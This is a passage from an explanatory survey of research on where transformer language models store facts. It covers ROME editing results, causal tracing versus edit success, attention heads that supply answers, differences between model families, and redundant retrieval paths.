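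The matrix $C$, which the researchers estimate from Wikipedia text, describes which activations tend to occur together. The new matrix returns exactly $v_*$ for the key $k_*$. For any other key $k$, the output changes in proportion to $k_*^\top C^{-1}k$. If $C$ were the identity and both keys had length 1 and an inner product of 0.1, the output for $k$ would change by a tenth as much as the output for $k_*$. Bau and colleagues used the same least-squares edit on image generators, but this form needs only one calculation once $k_*$ and $v_*$ are known.

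The main test used 7,500 false statements from CounterFact, a dataset that the researchers compiled for this purpose. The table's first two columns give the percentage of prompts for which the new answer was more probable than the true one. The last column gives the percentage of prompts about similar subjects for which the true answer remained more probable.

| GPT-2 XL | Edited statement | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
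|---|---|---|---|
| before editing | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| fine-tuning with small changes only | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Fine-tuning either spread the new answer to other subjects or failed on many paraphrases, while ROME largely avoided both problems. ROME's edits work in only one direction, as we would expect if the subject is the key and the answer is the value. For example, editing the Space Needle's location does not change which landmark the model associates with Seattle.

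Meng and colleagues also tried fine-tuning the query, key and value matrices of attention layer 33, again allowing only small changes, to make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model repeated the new fact for the original prompt but not for reworded ones, and it once placed the tower "right across from the Eiffel Tower". After a ROME edit, the model placed the tower across from St Peter's Basilica.

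This comparison is weaker than it looks because it changes both the sublayer and the editing method. The same kind of restricted fine-tuning also did badly on paraphrases in the main test. In addition, the attention edit did not change the output matrices, so a rank-one edit to an output-value matrix might have worked better.

### Does a successful edit show where the fact was?

Averaged over many facts, ROME's edits generalised best in the middle layers, near where tracing had found the largest effects. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether this match holds for individual facts. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J (28 layers, 6 billion parameters) knew, and used ROME to edit each one at nine layers. Their score is the rise in the new answer's probability after an edit, as a fraction of the largest possible rise.

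Tracing results barely predicted how well edits worked. If an edit works by overwriting the old fact, it should work best where tracing finds that fact. But at layer 6, the usual layer for ROME in this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was $-0.13$, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 per cent.

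Part of the reason may be that nearly every edit succeeded. ROME's average score was above 96 per cent at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But they found much the same with paraphrases, similar subjects, other editing methods and GPT-2 XL. Tracing helped slightly more, explaining an extra 3 per cent of the variation, when they made editing resemble tracing by fine-tuning the model to give the true answer despite noise in the subject.

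Hase and colleagues suggest that a transformer accumulates information over many layers, so an edit in one layer can override what several others contribute. ROME is well suited to this because it chooses $v_*$ for its effect on the final answer. A successful edit therefore shows that an MLP can store a fact in a form the model can use, but not that the same MLP stored the original fact. The result also isn't evidence that attention stores the fact instead, since they traced and edited only MLPs.

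### Heads that supply the answer

In Meng and colleagues' account, attention only has to copy a finished answer. Geva and colleagues' *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* examined this step in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using about 1,200 facts for each model.

"Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models" confirmed that early MLPs help add information about a subject to the vector at its last token. It scored every word in the vocabulary against that vector and took the top 50. In the upper layers, close to half of these words came from Wikipedia passages about the subject. For "Iron Man", they included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". In GPT-2 XL, setting the outputs of ten consecutive early MLPs to zero at that token cut the share of such words by about 88 per cent. Doing the same to attention cut it by less than 30 per cent.

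Attention then moves the answer to the end of the prompt. When the researchers stopped the last position from attending to the subject across a block of middle or upper layers, the probability of the answer fell by up to 60 per cent. They also scored the vocabulary against each sublayer's output at the last position. In GPT-2 XL, the top-scoring word matched the model's final answer in at least one attention layer for 68.2 per cent of prompts, and in at least one MLP layer for 31.3 per cent.

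Some of the heads involved extract the same attributes from a subject whatever relation the prompt asks about. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024), by Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, calls these "subject heads". Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still raises the score of "basketball". Other heads attend mainly to the relation. The right answer can then have the highest score because several components each add to it, as in Nichani and colleagues' attention-only construction.

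### Copying an answer and storing an association

A head that outputs "Paris" when it attends to "France" may be doing either of two things. An earlier MLP may have recalled the capital and added a vector $z_{\text{Paris}}$ to the residual stream, which the head only has to translate into an output. Or the head itself may link France to Paris. As lists of stored pairs, the two output-value matrices are

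$$W_{OV}^{\text{copy}} = \sum_{c} o_c\, z_c^\top, \qquad W_{OV}^{\text{store}} = \sum_{s} o_{a(s)}\, e_s^\top$$

where $c$ runs over cities, $s$ over countries, and $a(s)$ is the capital of $s$. The copying matrix contains no countries, so it would stay the same if every country moved its capital to another city on the list. The storing matrix would have to change.

The two heads produce the same output in normal use, but they respond differently to interventions:

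| Intervention | Copying head | Storing head |
|---|---|---|
| remove what the MLPs added to France's vector | no longer outputs Paris | still outputs Paris |
| add $z_{\text{Paris}}$ to Japan's vector | raises Paris | still favours Tokyo |
| multiply $W_{OV}$ by the embedding of France | Paris does not stand out | Paris scores highly |

Switching the head off, by contrast, can't distinguish them, because the model loses the answer in both cases.

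Geva and colleagues ran a version of the first test. They replaced the subject's later-layer vectors with early-layer ones in the input to attention, and the answer appeared in attention outputs up to 50 per cent less often. Attention therefore depends on what earlier layers add. But this doesn't prove that attention copies the answer from those layers, because a head that stores facts itself may also need them to combine the tokens of a name into one key.

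The answer ranked on average about 1,000th in the subject's vector, out of a vocabulary of about 50,000, but it was the top word in the attention output. The head is therefore not copying the subject's top word unchanged. It could still be translating an answer that the MLPs wrote in another direction, which this way of scoring words would miss.

The third test bypasses the MLPs. Geva and colleagues multiplied each head's output-value matrix by the embeddings of the subject's tokens and listed the ten highest-scoring words for each token. Where attention had supplied the answer, they found a head with the answer on one of these lists in 30.2 per cent of cases in GPT-2 XL and 39.3 per cent in GPT-J. The matches in GPT-2 XL were spread over 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45, and the heads with the most matches had hundreds. No MLP has acted on a raw embedding, so these matches cannot come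 from copying an MLP's output.

These percentages could underestimate storage in attention, because the test misses links whose key is a processed name. They could also overestimate it, because a token's embedding may already contain some facts about what the token names. Geva and colleagues looked at the top 50 words for the best single token of a subject's name and found that 19 per cent in GPT-2 XL and 29 per cent in GPT-J came from Wikipedia passages about that subject. If the embedding of "France" contains a code for Paris, a head that only selects capitals will pass the third test without storing anything about France.

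The fact-replacement test that Ravfogel and colleagues used on small models could be adapted to check whether the head selects a capital already encoded in a country's embedding or stores the capital itself. One could freeze the head and give it an embedding for an invented country, built to encode a chosen capital. The head should return that capital if it selects, but not if it stores, because it would have no entry for the new country.

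### Relations in the weights of newer models

Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, extended the third test from single facts to whole relations. For each head, they used the input embeddings, the output-value matrix and the output embeddings to score every pair of tokens. They then took a list of pairs such as France–Paris and Egypt–Cairo and counted how often the second token was among the head's highest-scoring outputs for the first. They tested 20 relations in six models, including the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, and found heads for these relations mostly in the middle and upper layers.

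The criterion is lenient. For most relations, the right token only has to be among the top 10 (top 25 in Llama, whose vocabulary is larger) for 15 per cent of the pairs. A head that meets the criterion for "country to capital" may therefore miss the capitals of most countries.

To test whether a head's weights predict what it does in use, Elhelo and Geva gave Llama 3.1 8B short prompts such as "This is a document about England" and looked at each head's output at the last word. The correlation between a head's score from its weights and its score in use was 0.85 for "country to capital", 0.62 for "country to language" and 0.45 for linking a work to its location.

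They then removed the heads that scored highest for a relation. The results below show accuracy on that relation before and after removal, the effect of removing random heads instead, and accuracy on other relations.

| Relation | Before | Those heads removed | Random heads removed | Other relations, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| country to capital | 97% | 0% | 95% | 89% → 90% |
| country to language | 100% | 8% | 96% | 89% → 89% |

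The researchers chose which heads to remove by their weights, and the heads that link France to Paris from the raw embedding turned out to be necessary for naming capitals. Removal alone could not have shown whether these heads store facts or copy them, but the two results together are the best evidence here that attention matrices contain factual associations that models use. However, in normal use these heads receive vectors that MLPs have already changed, so a head could contain the link and still produce "Paris" mainly by copying. The test also covers only pairs in which each item is a single token, so it works better for countries than for most people or buildings.

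### Early attention in Qwen models

Tracing results also vary between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) traced facts in 17 models, using samples of 100 facts that the models answered correctly. In most GPT and Llama models, early MLPs had the largest effects at the subject's last token, as Meng and colleagues had found. In Qwen models and the DeepSeek models derived from them, early attention also had a large effect, which exceeded that of the MLPs in the two small models the researchers examined most closely. Setting early attention outputs to zero at that token also made most Qwen models produce far fewer words related to the subject. Choe and colleagues conclude that these models store a substantial share of their facts in early attention.

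A third experiment gave a different result. The researchers restored the vector at the subject's last token but held one sublayer at its noisy value, choosing the layer where the effects were most concentrated. The table shows how much of the restoration effect this removed.

| Model | Attention held | MLP held |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
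| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

By this measure, the Qwen models depend on MLPs as heavily as Llama does. Choe and colleagues attribute the small effect of attention to information taking other routes around the blocked layer, and they trust the zeroing experiment more.

Another explanation also fits all three experiments. Early attention may collect the parts of a name at its last token, so that the MLPs can use the full name as a key. Restoring this attention would then help and removing it would hurt, even if it stored no facts. Holding it at its noisy value would have little effect once the restored vector contained the name. Choe and colleagues list how a model splits names into tokens as one possible cause of the differences between model families.

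Work from 2026 gives this reading some support. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* traces facts in LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Restoring the attention output of the first layer had an effect of 0.238, compared with 0.781 for restoring the MLPs in the next eight layers and 0.943 for restoring both. The paper interprets this as the MLPs retrieving the fact using what the first attention layer has written at the subject. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* proposes the same order for its small models, with attention passing on the identity of a sequence and the MLPs using it to retrieve what they have memorised.

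*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found the extra effect of early attention in Qwen and in Dream, a diffusion model that started from Qwen's weights. But in all four models it tested, including these two, the main early effect came from MLPs. The extra effect of early attention in Qwen therefore seems to be real, but the claim that it outweighs the effect of the early MLPs is less secure.

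*Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for models that answer spoken prompts. In its tracing experiments, MLPs in the middle layers of the language model had the largest effects, and attention had smaller, more widespread ones. The paper suggests from this that attention routes information and does not store facts. Tracing can't establish that attention doesn't store facts, because it measures how much a head's output matters without showing whether the head copied the answer or supplied it from its own weights.

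### Several layers for one fact

There may be no single place where a model retrieves a fact, though all these experiments look for one. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) searched for the layers that a subject's vectors have to pass through before the model can answer. They used 2,000 facts for each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers).

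For a prompt such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", the researchers first found the earliest layer after which they could freeze Merkel's vectors and still get "German". On average, this was layer 4.6 in Llama and layer 8.0 in Qwen. They then tried to skip layers before that point by replacing Merkel's vectors in each skipped layer with those of Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English, so that the layer could not contribute the right answer.

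| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| average length of the path, counting the embeddings | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| facts with a second, different path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| average length of the second path | 9.5 | 10.5 |

Most facts needed several layers, and most also had a backup route through later layers. For about a third of the facts, the researchers could join the start of one route to the end of the other.

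Hochman and colleagues use this to explain why tracing does not predict edit success. If an answer needs several steps, an edit can work by changing any necessary step, even one that doesn't contain the fact. Backup routes also make experiments that switch off components harder to interpret, because a component that stores a fact may seem unimportant if the model can recover the answer another way. However, the backup routes appeared only when the researchers interfered with the model, so they may be remnants of training that it never uses in normal operation.

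The search treats each layer as a unit, so it does not separate the work of attention from that of MLPs. In about 15 per cent of the paths, however, later tokens had to read the correct subject in the first layer, where attention receives the embeddings before any MLP has acted. Hochman and colleagues had not expected this, because they assumed the model could not have computed the answer so early. The heads in that layer may only be passing the subject's name to other positions, or they may already be supplying an association from their own weights. Researchers could check this directly by multiplying the heads' output-value matrices by the subjects' embeddings, as Elhelo and Geva do.
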